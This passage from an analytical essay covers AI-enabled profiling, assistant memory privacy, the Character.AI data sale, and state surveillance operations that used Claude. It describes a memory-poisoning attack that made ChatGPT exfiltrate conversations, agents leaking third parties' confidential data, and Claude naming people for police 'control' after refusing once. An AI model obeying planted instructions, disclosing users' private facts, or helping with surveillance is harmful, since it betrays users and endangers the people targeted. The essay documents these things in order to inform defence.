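*AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), an article on the study by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, describes one volunteer's attempt to mislead the agent. The volunteer invented a girlfriend in the acknowledgments of a paper, changed a birth year and home town on social media, and slightly altered internship dates on LinkedIn. The agent detected the inconsistencies and wrote in the dossier that the subject was deliberately obscuring the facts. Only the invented girlfriend had any effect, and checking that story added just 5% to the cost. This is a single case, but it suggests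 that it would be difficult to restore practical obscurity with a few false details.

### The comparison with private investigators

For a more objective test, Paleka and colleagues hired three professional investigators at an average of $72 an hour. They and the agent answered 88 questions about seven volunteers, on topics such as family, relationships and where they lived. Antipov reports that the investigators could use their usual tools, paid databases and AI services. They spent about four hours on each volunteer and answered 55% of the questions correctly, at an average cost of $284 per person. The agent reached the same score for $16 per person. At an average of $70 per person, it answered 78% correctly. It also correctly answered 15 questions that none of the investigators got right.

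The investigators could not interview witnesses, visit places or consult records that are not online, which are a large part of their job. The result therefore applies only to online research, where an agent should be at its best. The sample is also small, with seven subjects and three investigators. Asking 88 questions does not fully make up for this, because the questions about each subject are related: if a person is hard to find, about a dozen answers are affected.

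The comparison also covers only about four hours of human work. The agent did better with a larger budget, and the investigators might have done better with more time, so the comparison doesn't show that they could never have reached 78%. But four more hours would have cost about another $284, four times what the agent spent in total. The agent would still be cheaper even if the measurements were off by a good deal.

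### Errors in the dossiers

Almost 97% of the participants found at least one mistake in their dossier. But when the researchers checked the dossiers of 20 volunteers in detail, they found only about 3% of the claims false and could not settle another 2%. Both results can be true because the dossiers are so long. If each of 100 claims independently has a 3% chance of being false, there is a 95% chance that at least one is false.

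Some mistakes were harmless. For example, the agent thought a Facebook account that a family had created for its cat belonged to a volunteer's sister. But it also wrongly accused one participant of exaggerating their achievements, which the participant said could ruin a career. 爱范儿 reports that 13% of the false statements assessed in the study could have caused serious harm. If a dossier contains 300 claims, which is plausible for its length, about nine would be false and about one of those could cause serious harm. A reader who finds the other 291 claims correct has little reason to doubt the harmful one.

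Omissions are harder to notice. In Casoria and Romano's test of 14 cybersecurity professionals, the agent missed 25 facts, and 20 of them were about the person with the most material, about 114,000 tokens. This is only one case, but language models are known to do worse on very long inputs, so a file on someone who posts constantly may have more gaps than its length suggests.

### What 10,000 files would cost

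The table below multiplies the prices from these studies to show what a larger operation might cost. The first row uses the basic dossiers that Chen and colleagues' agent compiled for less than $3 each, and the last uses the volunteers' estimate of 30 hours at the investigators' hourly rate.

| Work on each person | Cost per person | Cost for 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Basic dossier by an agent | Under $3 | Under $30,000 |
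| Attempt by an agent to name an account's owner | $1–$4 | $10,000–$40,000 |
| Questions answered by an agent, 55% correct | $16 | $160,000 |
| Questions answered by an agent, 78% correct | $70 | $700,000 |
| Full dossier by an agent | $100 | $1 million |
| Questions answered by an investigator, 55% correct | $284 | $2.84 million |
| 30 hours of an investigator's time | $2,160 | $21.6 million |

The rows are for different products, so the fairest comparison is between the two that end at 55%, which differ in cost by $2.68 million. At four hours per person profiled, the investigators would need 40,000 hours, or a year's work for about 20 people. An operator would also have to hire them and rely on all of them to keep quiet. Agents can work in parallel, without the risk that an investigator will talk to a journalist.

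The change matters less for someone obsessed with one person. A stalker with $284 could already hire an investigator, although the investigator might ask questions or refuse. But someone can now investigate everyone who signed a petition or works for a certain company, without first deciding who is interesting.

The totals assume that 10,000 strangers would be as easy to research as the people in the studies, and they exclude the cost of using the results. At 240 words a minute, a person would need almost an hour to read one 12,800-word dossier and about four and a half years of full-time work to read all 10,000. At $72 an hour, that adds roughly $640,000, and checking the claims would cost far more. If the error rate stayed the same, about 9,700 of the files would contain at least one mistake. An operator could have a model pick out the interesting files, but then nobody would catch those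 mistakes before acting on them.

Deanonymization has the same problem. If the LinkedIn system achieved 55% recall at 90% precision for 10,000 people, it would find the right account for 5,500 of them and assign a stranger's posts to about 610 others.

### The cost of keeping a file up to date

These prices are for writing each dossier once. Ongoing surveillance requires repeating the work, and persistent memory might save money by letting an agent update a dossier instead of rebuilding it. Rebuilding a $100 dossier every month would cost $1,200 per person per year. If an update cost a tenth as much as a new dossier, the first dossier and 11 monthly updates would cost $210. For 10,000 people, the annual bill would fall from $12 million to $2.1 million.

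The figure of one tenth is an assumption, but there are reasons to expect an update to be cheaper than a first search. Much of the work in a first search is establishing which accounts and records belong to the subject and which belong to a namesake. A saved file already records this, so the agent can go straight to the known pages that change often, such as a social media account or a club's results.

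The saving could also be small. An agent that only revisits known pages will miss a new account that the subject opens under a different name, so it would have to repeat the broad search from time to time. It would also have to recheck old entries for mistakes.

No published study appears to have measured the cost of keeping a profile current, and neither Lermen and colleagues nor Paleka and colleagues tested it. The nearest figures come from Dai and colleagues' experiments with an assistant's conversation history, in which stored notes had saved at least as much as they cost by the fourth question. Their system only had to search text it already had, whereas a profiling agent has to check outside sources for changes.

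The split Reddit histories offer some indirect evidence that an old file stays useful. A summary of someone's earlier comments was often enough to recognise their writing after a one-year gap. An operator who had saved such a summary might therefore be able to find the person again after they switched accounts. But both halves of each history came from a single account, and people who switch accounts to escape attention would presumably take more care not to be recognised.

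Neither study isolates the effect of memory. Lermen and colleagues tested their system without its reasoning step, but they did not compare an attacker who had kept records from earlier sessions with one who had not. Paleka and colleagues varied the agent's budget, and the rise from 55% to 78% shows that a larger budget helps. But a larger budget allows more searching, reading and reasoning at the same time, and any of these could explain the rise.

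## What personal assistants remember about their users and who can obtain it

A personal assistant gets information directly from its user, who may mention things that appear nowhere online, while an agent that profiles a stranger has to search for its material. For a long time, outsiders could only guess what assistants remembered, because the assistants' notes are stored in private accounts. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined real notes in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* by asking ChatGPT users to donate their data.

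### What ChatGPT had saved about 65 people

The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, entitles people to a copy of the data that a company holds on them. Eighty regular users obtained their ChatGPT histories from OpenAI and gave them to the researchers. Each had used ChatGPT for at least 90 days and had at least 100 conversations with it. About a third lived in the United States and most of the others in Europe. Nearly three quarters were men.

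The histories show when ChatGPT added an entry to its list of saved memories and which message came just before. The researchers found 2,050 entries, which belonged to 65 of the 80 people. They searched the messages for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget". Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed such a request, so ChatGPT had created the other 96% unprompted. The search would have missed requests in unusual wording, but probably too few to change the result much. This behavior matches OpenAI's documentation, which tells users that ChatGPT may save useful details without a request.

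The contents fit OpenAI's description less well. The company says it trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asks. Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the entries by the GDPR's definitions. It classed 28% as containing personal data and 7% as containing the types of data the law protects most strictly, such as health and religion. About a third of the people had health information on their list. These figures are rough, because GPT-4o's labels matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time in a sample. The 28% also leaves out entries that the law would cover. The GDPR counts any information relating to an identifiable person as personal data, which would include almost everything in a named account, even a taste in music.

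The researchers also looked for entries about a person's inner life, using seven categories from psychology that include emotions, desires and beliefs. GPT-4o assigned at least one category to 52% of the entries. These entries vary widely, from a user's fear of failure over career decisions to a user's comparison of their own hair to a basket of bananas. Nearly three quarters of them contained a desire, which can be an ordinary preference or goal.

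Still, some of the notes contain information that a public web search is unlikely to turn up. One note recorded that the user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because of money problems and limited access to doctors.

The paper's claim that 84% of the memories were grounded in what users had said is based on word overlap. On average, 84% of the words in each memory also appeared in the user's messages or earlier memories. Common words turn up in any long history, so this measure can't distinguish a true memory from a false one that uses the same words. In a more informative test, GPT-4o judged that 77% of the memories repeated or paraphrased something the user had said, 14% were logical inferences, and 9% had weak support or none. Some in the last group came from uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't see. Others were a slight stretch, as when someone asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT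 noted that the user likes Nirvana.

So the notes are mostly faithful, which makes them useful to the user and to anyone else who obtains them. Besides the notes, ChatGPT can also refer to past conversations.

### Rewording a question before sending it

Dash and colleagues also built a defence called Attribution Shield. A language model on the user's side reads each message before it goes to ChatGPT and predicts what ChatGPT might store. If the prediction is sensitive, the tool suggests a rewording that asks the same thing without tying it to the user. For example, it turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about strategies for quitting.

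The researchers tested two versions of the tool on about 36 messages. They showed GPT-4o each original message beside its replacement and asked which revealed less about the user's own actions. It chose the replacement in 94% of cases for the first version and in all cases for the second. Human annotators judged that ChatGPT's answers remained as useful in 87% of cases for the first version and 91% for the second.

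That result is promising for a small test, but it covers only wording. The researchers did not check whether ChatGPT saved fewer sensitive memories afterwards. The question about cannabis also stays in the account's history, where OpenAI could still draw the obvious conclusion. Some questions also depend on the personal details. In one example, a woman described her weight, symptoms and a high blood sugar reading and asked about diabetes. One suggested replacement asked how to tell whether someone has diabetes from their personal data and symptoms, but left out the data.

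### Advertising

OpenAI uses ChatGPT's memories to personalise answers and can now also use them to choose advertisements. ChatGPT's free version and its cheapest subscription, Go, show ads. OpenAI explains in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* that it matches ads to the topic of the conversation and to past chats, among other signals. According to an OpenAI help page, ChatGPT may use memories and recent chats to select an ad if ad personalisation and memory are both on.

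According to Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, users who decline personalisation still get ads based on the current topic and limited information such as general location and device type. The settings include a separate switch for past chats and memory. Users can also avoid ads by paying for a subscription or by accepting fewer messages per day on the free version.

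OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers cannot see anyone's chats or memories, only totals such as the number of views and clicks. If this is true, OpenAI sells access to people who fit a profile but keeps the profile to itself. A click may still reveal some information about the user, because the advertiser then knows that OpenAI's system matched the ad to this visitor.

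Ads also don't appear in sensitive chats, according to the help page. That rule governs where ads may appear, so it wouldn't by itself stop a memory from a sensitive chat from affecting an ad in a later chat. In terms of contextual integrity, the information has stayed with the same recipient, but the terms of its use have changed. Someone who mentioned back pain to get advice may now see an ad for mattresses. Many people won't mind this, but it affects a very large number of users. OpenAI put ChatGPT's audience at 1.2 billion people a week in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), an October announcement of new ad formats.

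### Telling the wrong person

An assistant can also reveal a memory by accident. For example, it might include something from the user's medical history in a letter to a landlord. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark to measure how often this happens.

The researchers generated ten fictional people, each with about 147 stored facts on subjects such as health, money and legal trouble. They also wrote 49 tasks, each with a recipient, such as applying to a bank officer for a loan. GPT-5 then judged whether each fact was necessary or inappropriate for each task, in the role of three kinds of people, from very private to unconcerned about privacy. The researchers kept only the judgements on which all three agreed. An average task had about 7 necessary facts and 84 inappropriate ones.

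The model under test received all of a person's memories along with a task, and wrote the message to the recipient five times. Another model checked which facts each draft revealed. The researchers calculated two scores:

- **Violation** is the share of facts that appeared at least once in a message to someone who should not have received them.
- **Completeness** is the average share of the necessary facts that a message included.

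| Model | Violation | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

The violation score is strict because revealing a fact inappropriately even once counts. If a model has a 5% chance of revealing a fact in each draft, the chance that it does so at least once in five drafts is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. In this benchmark, an average fact was inappropriate for about 26 tasks, so at five drafts per task the model had about 130 chances to reveal it. GPT-5 had revealed 0.1% of the facts inappropriately after one task and 9.6% after 40 tasks. The table's 25.1% counts all five drafts of every message. Most people send only one, so 9.6% is probably closer to what a regular user would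 see.

Some disclosures were serious, such as a message to a landlord saying that the user's nursing licence had been suspended and one to an emergency room mentioning a withheld bonus. GPT-5 usually picked the right subject but included too much about it. When it wrote to a financial aid office, it shared 82% of the necessary financial facts and 14% of the unnecessary ones.

Mireshghallah and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between privacy and usefulness. They found one within GPT-5, which left out more of the necessary facts when they told it to be careful. The comparison between models supports a trade-off less clearly. GPT-5 has the second-lowest violation score and the third-highest completeness, while Mistral 7B does badly on both. GPT-5 may also have benefited from having its own judgements used as the answer key.

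Training can also reduce violations. *It Takes Two* (2026) describes a training method that cut a small open-weight model's violation rate from about 26% to under 5% on the same benchmark. But in *Privacy Collapse* (2026), models trained further to be more helpful became worse at judging which memories to withhold.

The fictional people had unusually eventful lives, and the prompt told the models to take the memories into account. A real user could also read the letter and delete the sentence about the licence before sending it. The user doesn't get that chance when an agent sends messages by itself. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer and must pick out what they need from several applications. In live runs that produced a message or document, Claude Opus 4.7 disclosed something inappropriate in 6 of 14 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 8 of 10. The samples are small,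 and the information came from open applications rather than saved memories. But these two models had leaked the least in a larger simulated test. In one run, Sonnet 4.6 put confidential personnel information about three employees, none of them the agent's user, into a status update for colleagues.

### Secrets that nobody told the assistant

CIMemories supplied each sensitive fact directly. An assistant can also infer one from harmless notes, as the invented profiling agent did when it worked out Nora Velling's train home. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions an appointment date in one session and a booking code in another. In a third session, a public directory shows that the code stands for a counselling programme at a particular clinic. The assistant can then work out where the user is going and why.

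The researchers wrote 288 cases like this and ran them through six memory systems. They later gave the assistant an ordinary task that did not require it to state the secret, such as writing to reschedule a payment, and instructed it not to volunteer private facts. A case counted as a disclosure if at least two of three answers linked the right person to the service, the place and the date.

This happened in 5.9% of cases with the best memory system and 13.9% with the worst. When the model received the complete history instead of selected notes, the rate was 22.9%. An assistant with a memory system may therefore disclose less than one that rereads everything, partly because some of the clues are never saved in the notes. The system with the lowest rate supplied all the necessary details in only 60% of trials.

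These figures are for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model. A stronger model might disclose less, but it might also be better at connecting the clues. Either way, checking each note for sensitive content before storing it would not prevent this kind of disclosure, because none of the notes is sensitive on its own.

### Courts and litigants

A court can order a provider to keep or hand over any user data the provider can read. In May 2025 a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company over copyright and wanted the conversations as possible evidence. The order remained in force until that September. Nobody suspected the users of wrongdoing, and most had no connection to the case.

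The order concerned conversations, but providers also store memory entries, and the same reasoning could apply to those. Police can also obtain stored data with a warrant. Providers have much less to hand over if they cannot read the data, as would be the case with the encrypted version of Muse that Meta is planning.

### The sale of Character.AI

A company's promises about user data may not hold after the company fails. Character.AI, which lets people talk with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its business up for auction. Users often talk to the same character for weeks or months, and the company stores every exchange, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026).

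The first bidder was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which offered $10 million. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the bidder had existed for one day when Character.AI selected it. Character.AI tried to keep the owner's identity secret. The judge allowed the bid only if the company named the backer, which turned out to be the New York investment firm Octave Advisors.

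On November 23, 42 attorneys general, from 41 states and the District of Columbia, filed an objection to a plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) sets out their case. The sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to registered minors. The chats included conversations about self-harm and suicidal thoughts, some of them with characters posing as therapists. Each chat was linked to the user's profile and IP address, and to a risk score if Character.AI had flagged the user.

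The attorneys general objected above all to the terms, under which the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour requests to delete data, and could resell the chats. Yet Character.AI had told users in that policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". Rijo (2026) points out in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the existing promises to users would end when the sale closed, unless the judge wrote new duties into the order.

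Smirks and Pangs won Character.ai's bankruptcy auction in early December. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the total bid at more than $32 million, including the $24.7 million in cash. That price also covers the apps, the brand and the AI models, so it doesn't show what the chats alone are worth.

Character.AI disputes that this is a sale to a data buyer. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company says that user information is moving with the platform so that people can keep their characters and chat histories. It also says that no under-18 accounts or associated data will be transferred.

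This answers one of the main objections, at least for users whose age the company knows. Children who registered as adults might still be included. The company also says the buyer is committed to high privacy standards, but this is weaker than a legal duty to delete data on request or not to resell it. As of December 5 the chats had not been transferred. The court is due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8, and Character.AI expects to complete it around the end of the month.

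Anyone who has the raw chats can turn them into profiles. Dash and colleagues got open-weight models to imitate ChatGPT's note-taking, and their annotators rated roughly four in five of the notes as very similar to ChatGPT's own. The models needed 130 to 390 milliseconds per message, so processing all 22,971 messages from the study's conversations would take between 50 minutes and two and a half hours. A rule that covered only an assistant's saved memories would therefore do little to prevent this profiling if the conversations themselves could be sold.

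### Family members and attackers

Some of the people who can access an assistant's memory live with its user. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of earlier research, describes how people who share an account or a voice assistant can come across each other's disclosures. This takes no technical skill, and a controlling partner who knows the password could read the entire list of memories, including notes about plans to leave.

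Strangers need to find a weakness in the system to reach an assistant's memory. Researchers have tested two main attacks, extracting what is already stored and planting something new.

*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) examines whether an assistant's ordinary output reveals information in its memory, even if it never states that information. In one experiment, the researchers gave a model 15 random facts about a fictional user, such as a pregnancy, and tried to infer from its output whether a particular fact was among them. They also tested whether they could recover social security numbers from personal assistants that ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The attacker needs access to the assistant's output, which most strangers don't have, but someone who exchanges messages with another person's agent does.

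Memory poisoning can do lasting damage because the attacker needs to succeed only once. In September 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a malicious web page or document could plant an instruction in the memory of ChatGPT's Mac app. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations, including those in new sessions, to a server that Rehberger controlled. The user only had to get ChatGPT to process the page or document. OpenAI then stopped the app from sending data out this way.

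Later tests suggest that the underlying problem remains. Researchers tried 310 cases of memory poisoning on two open-source agents, using several memory systems and 2026 models, including GPT-5.5. The planted content stayed in memory in 84% of cases, and in 50% it went on to cause the intended harm, which was not always a data leak. The agent was certain to encounter the malicious text in these tests, so an attack on a real user is probably much less likely to succeed.

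None of these experiments involved real victims. A security firm discovered the flaw behind the EchoLeak email attack and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed it and said that no customers had been affected. Real attacks may have gone unnoticed, since the victim of a poisoned memory might see nothing unusual. But the best-documented cases of personal information reaching someone unexpected have more ordinary causes, such as the court order against OpenAI or the careless permission that led a buyer to Matt Robb's house.

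### What users would lose without memory

Storing nothing would be the simplest protection against all of this, but many people want their assistant to remember. Twenty-five of the participants in Dash and colleagues' study had asked ChatGPT at least once to save, change or delete a memory. The user with money problems and little access to doctors presumably benefits if ChatGPT remembers a medical history. Similarly, leaving all the chats out of the Character.AI sale would protect users' privacy, but it would also end conversations that some of them have kept up for months.

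Yang and colleagues measured the benefit of memory in their test of six memory systems. Without history, the model fully or partly declined 53% of the requests, and its answers averaged 0.94 out of 3 for helpfulness. With memory, it declined at most 10%, and the average rose to between 1.68 and 1.82. The share of tasks it fully completed rose much less, from 13% to between 14% and 20%. The model was small and the tasks referred to earlier sessions, so the results are weak evidence of how much memory helps with everyday questions.

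Users also seem to care about the conditions under which an assistant shares what it knows about them. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) cites a survey in which 300 ChatGPT users judged whether various uses of their information were appropriate. Safeguards such as anonymization affected their judgements more than the recipient's trustworthiness did. The paper also cites research showing that users weigh the benefits of disclosure against risks they understand poorly.

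Memory may lead people to disclose more. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) simulated 80 sessions for each of 300 fictional users. Memory improved the assistant's help, but over time it also led users to reveal more about themselves. In a pilot with eight real people, all of them revealed more personal attributes with memory on, despite instructions not to state any. In the simulations, filters reduced the leakage but also made the help worse. An assistant with a mild filter still did better than one without memory, but a strict filter removed most of that advantage.

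## State and commercial surveillance operations that used AI

A company that can read its users' chats can detect when users are spying on other people. The fullest public account of such users is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which describes accounts the company had banned. Its surveillance chapter covers operations from January to July 2026 that Anthropic links to state agencies in China, Iran and Mali, to their contractors and to a commercial intelligence vendor. The operators used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more powerful Fable and Mythos.

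Anthropic labels each group with a number and the letters GTG, for Generative Threat Group. The table lists the six main cases.

| Case | People watched | Claude's work | Lasting record | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious affairs desk, China (GTG-14020) | Clergy, Tibetan Buddhists, Falun Gong members | Wrote dossiers and daily digests | Dossiers in standard templates | Thousands of investigations a month; consequences unknown |
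| "Stability maintenance", China (GTG-14021) | Petitioners, dissidents, activists abroad | Ran a monitoring routine, wrote briefings | Police database, skills, a manual | Ten people named for "control"; outcome unknown |
| Uyghurs in Syria (GTG-14010) | Uyghur soldiers and people with access to them | Profiled people, drafted messages to them | Structured records in Chinese | Live conversations; no recruit reported |
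| Two security units, Iran (GTG-34007) | Iranians at home and abroad | Wrote software, analysed tweets | Arman, a central case system | Tools in use; 39 accounts singled out |
| Lakana 360, Mali (GTG-50027) | Users of about 25 million SIM cards | Wrote software | The platform's own storage | System deployed |
| Commercial platform (GTG-54009) | Social media users in Iran and the Gulf | Classified posts, wrote for fake personas | The vendor's platform | Banned at the pilot stage |

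In some of these cases, operators used Claude to study people directly, and in others they used it to write software that officials used for the same purpose. Operators who lose access to Claude need a replacement to continue the direct analysis, but software that Claude has already finished keeps running.

### Claude as an analyst

An operator that Anthropic believes served the Chinese state ran four lines of work at once. For the operator's religious affairs desk, Claude read sources in several languages and wrote a dossier on each person in Chinese, with standard headings for China-related activities, scandals and *zhuashou*. The word literally means something to grab hold of, and the Communist Party's United Front Work Department uses it to mean leverage over a person.

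The targets included Catholic cardinals, the leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, the Tibetan administration in exile and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Some targets were private citizens. The operator collected birth dates, immigration dates, social media accounts and floor plans of religious venues.

A blank template, like a skill, contains no personal data, but its fields list what to look for, including a weakness to exploit. Using the same template each month also makes it easy to compare new and old files on the same person.

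Anthropic says that the desk once had many teams of analysts and is now a single office that produces thousands of investigations per month. The case study doesn't explain how the company knows the earlier size, what counts as an investigation or what happened to the people in the files. It describes a daily reporting cycle that covered nine platforms, including WeChat and LinkedIn, which one person could hardly have kept up by hand.

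The three accounts in GTG-14021 served what Chinese officials call stability maintenance, the suppression of unrest and dissent. A municipal cyber police unit gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, custom skills for collecting posts through a browser, querying a government surveillance database and sending daily reports to supervisors. This is the surveillance case closest to an agent with a memory of its subjects, because the agent could look up what the authorities already had on file.

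A local state security bureau used Claude to write daily briefings on dissidents and human rights groups overseas. It asked Claude for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, which would help someone photograph or confront the marchers. The bureau also wrote a manual of its procedure, including instructions for making Claude play an intelligence analyst, so that colleagues could repeat the work.

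A police academy student used the third account. Claude refused once, then named ten private citizens for "control". This term can mean stopping people before they petition the authorities, summoning them for coercive interviews, or monitoring their movements and messages. The case study does not report whether the police acted on the list.

Anthropic attributes a similar operation, GTG-14022, with medium confidence to a contractor for the Chinese government. The contractor had Claude turn 15 to 30 or more news articles a day into briefings for officials and score each item for political sensitivity. The instructions were in a manual under version control, which keeps earlier versions and shows what changed.

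In an operation in Syria, Claude helped an operator profile people and talk to them. The operator, who worked in Chinese and did not know Arabic, used separate software to extract messages from over 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude then matched identities across platforms and picked out people who were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned. The operator also looked for people with relatives in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region in China. A recruiter can use such relatives as leverage only if China's domestic security services cooperate.

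The operator wanted to find informants on the new Syrian army's Uyghur units, which China regards as terrorist. Over several days, Claude drafted approaches in Syrian Arabic and translated the targets' replies as they arrived, and the operator offered to pay for information. Anthropic suspects that the results went to a case officer, but it doesn't report that anyone agreed to inform.

The commercial case ended much earlier. Anthropic links it to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor, or to someone acting for it. The account gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time and had it estimate each author's location, politics and demographic group, such as clerical, military or diaspora. Claude attached a confidence rating to each estimate, which is more careful than presenting guesses as facts, although a model can give a wrong guess a high rating.

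The account also created more than 255 synthetic social media accounts, probably for later use. Reporting in 2023 by the journalism network Forbidden Stories supports Anthropic's attribution. It described a similar S2T product, using a brochure found in leaked Colombian military files. The brochure advertised the ability to infiltrate private chat groups and compromise devices. Anthropic found no evidence that the vendor had taken those steps against real targets before the ban in June 2026.

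### Claude as a programmer

The two Iranian units used Claude to write software and to analyse people. Anthropic banned 16 accounts and is highly confident that the units belong to Iran's paramilitary and domestic security apparatus. Both units fed data into a central case-management system named Arman. A subject's file in Arman contains their national ID, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and has a tab labelled "action".

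One unit, part of an organisation with offices across Iran's provinces, used Claude to build a web interface for Arman and to analyse 155,216 tweets, from which it picked 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The other unit, in the city of Qom, used Claude to write data collection tools, including a Firefox extension disguised as a prayer-times utility that harvested the identities of social media users. Other operatives then used these tools to profile Iranians.

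The provincial organisation claimed to have surveilled and profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. Even if that number is right, it doesn't measure Claude's contribution. Claude worked from Arman's existing source code, and without its help the organisation might have profiled many of the same people using a clumsier interface.

Anthropic believes that a consultant in Bamako, Mali, working with the state intelligence service, used Claude to do most of the engineering for a surveillance system called Lakana 360. The system monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks and collects call records, text messages and voice traffic. It can recognise a person's voice when they switch to a new SIM card, flag people who use encryption and infer secret meetings. It also checks people against the national biometric registry.

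A language model in the system writes a dossier on any phone number an officer enters. Malian law requires a court order for some of the underlying records. At the operator's request, the component that writes the dossiers no longer prompts the user for one, and it retains data indefinitely.

Because the records are kept indefinitely, officers do not need to choose their targets in advance. If a student who goes to a political meeting this year runs for office in ten years, the calls made around that meeting could still be on file. Lakana 360 can record a person's activity as it happens, whereas the agents in the profiling studies had to reconstruct a person's past from whatever was online.

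The figure of 25 million describes the platform's reach, not the number of dossiers or of people, who can each own several SIM cards. One sentence in the case study seems to suggest that Claude also generated the dossiers, but Anthropic's overview says that Claude designed the software and did not analyse the dossiers. The finished platform runs on other models on local machines, and Al-Monitor's *Weapons, spyware and AI scams* (2026), an AFP news agency story, notes that Anthropic could not disable it.

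Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented cases in which Malian security services detained or abducted journalists and opposition figures. Anthropic doesn't connect any of these cases to Lakana 360.

### Where the records lay

Anthropic does not mention an assistant's built-in memory feature in any of the six cases. The lasting information about people was stored in Arman, Lakana 360, a Chinese government database and documents that the operators had Claude produce. It is unclear where the religious affairs desk filed its dossiers, but their official formats suggest an office archive. Another operation that Anthropic links to Iran, GTG-30004, started from an existing list of targets and used Claude to add information about hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora.

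Security services have good reasons to keep their own records. Colleagues can search a shared database, a foreign AI company cannot read it, and it remains available if the company bans the account. Switching off Claude's memory feature would probably have made little difference to these operations.

Here, a database counts as an agent's persistent memory only if the agent can read it later. The Chinese police unit's agent queried its database directly, and the model inside Lakana 360 writes from stored data, so both databases qualify. Arman, however, seems to be mainly a system for human officers, who would read its files through the interface Claude built.

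Anthropic could detect notes stored in its own product more easily than files on a ministry's server. Its case studies mention no such notes, which is some evidence that the operations didn't use them, although the company doesn't say whether its investigators looked.

The nearest exception is in Anthropic's chapter on influence operations. People the company links to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group, used a shared agent platform based on Claude, in which each workspace had its own long-term memory files. They also analysed about 52,000 archived messages to build psychological dossiers on dozens of people in Iran. But the memory files that Anthropic describes contained working rules, such as approved sources and ways to avoid detection, and Anthropic doesn't say that the dossiers were stored with them.

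### What OpenAI found

OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes banned accounts that appeared to belong to people connected with Chinese government bodies. Many of these users wanted help with paperwork for surveillance projects. One asked for project plans and promotional material for a social media "probe" that would scan X, Facebook, Reddit and other platforms for political, ethnic and religious content. Another wanted a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by Uyghurs whom the authorities consider high-risk.

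Neither user asked ChatGPT to do the monitoring, and OpenAI could not confirm that any government body had used the tools. Other users tried to investigate people, for example by asking who had organised a petition in Mongolia, but ChatGPT returned only public information and did not identify the organisers. GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) describes an earlier case in which operators used ChatGPT to debug code for a monitoring tool that they claimed sent Chinese security services real-time reports about protests in the West.

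The two companies have different customers and chose their cases separately, so the contrast between their cases is weak evidence that officials moved from writing proposals in 2025 to running daily surveillance with AI in 2026.

A later case shows how little of an operation a provider may see. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a person associated with Chinese law enforcement who used ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations" against critics of the Communist Party. According to the reports, the operations used AI systematically for monitoring and profiling. They appear to have relied on locally run open-weight models, including the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, though OpenAI could not confirm this. If they did, the surveillance ran on computers that no provider supervises.

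The user also claimed that the teams had created a website with sensitive personal information about more than 20 dissidents, to put psychological pressure on them. OpenAI had already linked a website with the same distinctive name to a Chinese influence operation in 2024. Knowing that a dossier exists and that others can read it can be enough to harm its subject.

The status reports described dissidents who had lost followers, posted less or given up. OpenAI takes these claims seriously but could not verify all of them. The public posts often had little reach. In one update, the user counted more than 50,000 posts, fewer than 150 of which received over 300 shares or comments.

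One of the targets was the X account "Teacher Li Is Not Your Teacher", which publishes protest footage and censored news from China. The cyber police unit in Anthropic's report also tracked it. The overlap makes both reports more credible, though any Chinese unit in this field would probably take an interest in such a prominent critic.

The user's documents also mentioned 300 operators in one province. If that is accurate, this work still required a large staff, even with AI. Harassing people through thousands of fake accounts may take more staff than writing dossiers about them.

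### How far the providers' evidence reaches

A provider sees only what passes through its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that operators may use different models at different stages of their work. In the Syrian case, the bulk collection of messages happened outside Claude. Operators who rely entirely on open-weight models might never appear in a provider's report.

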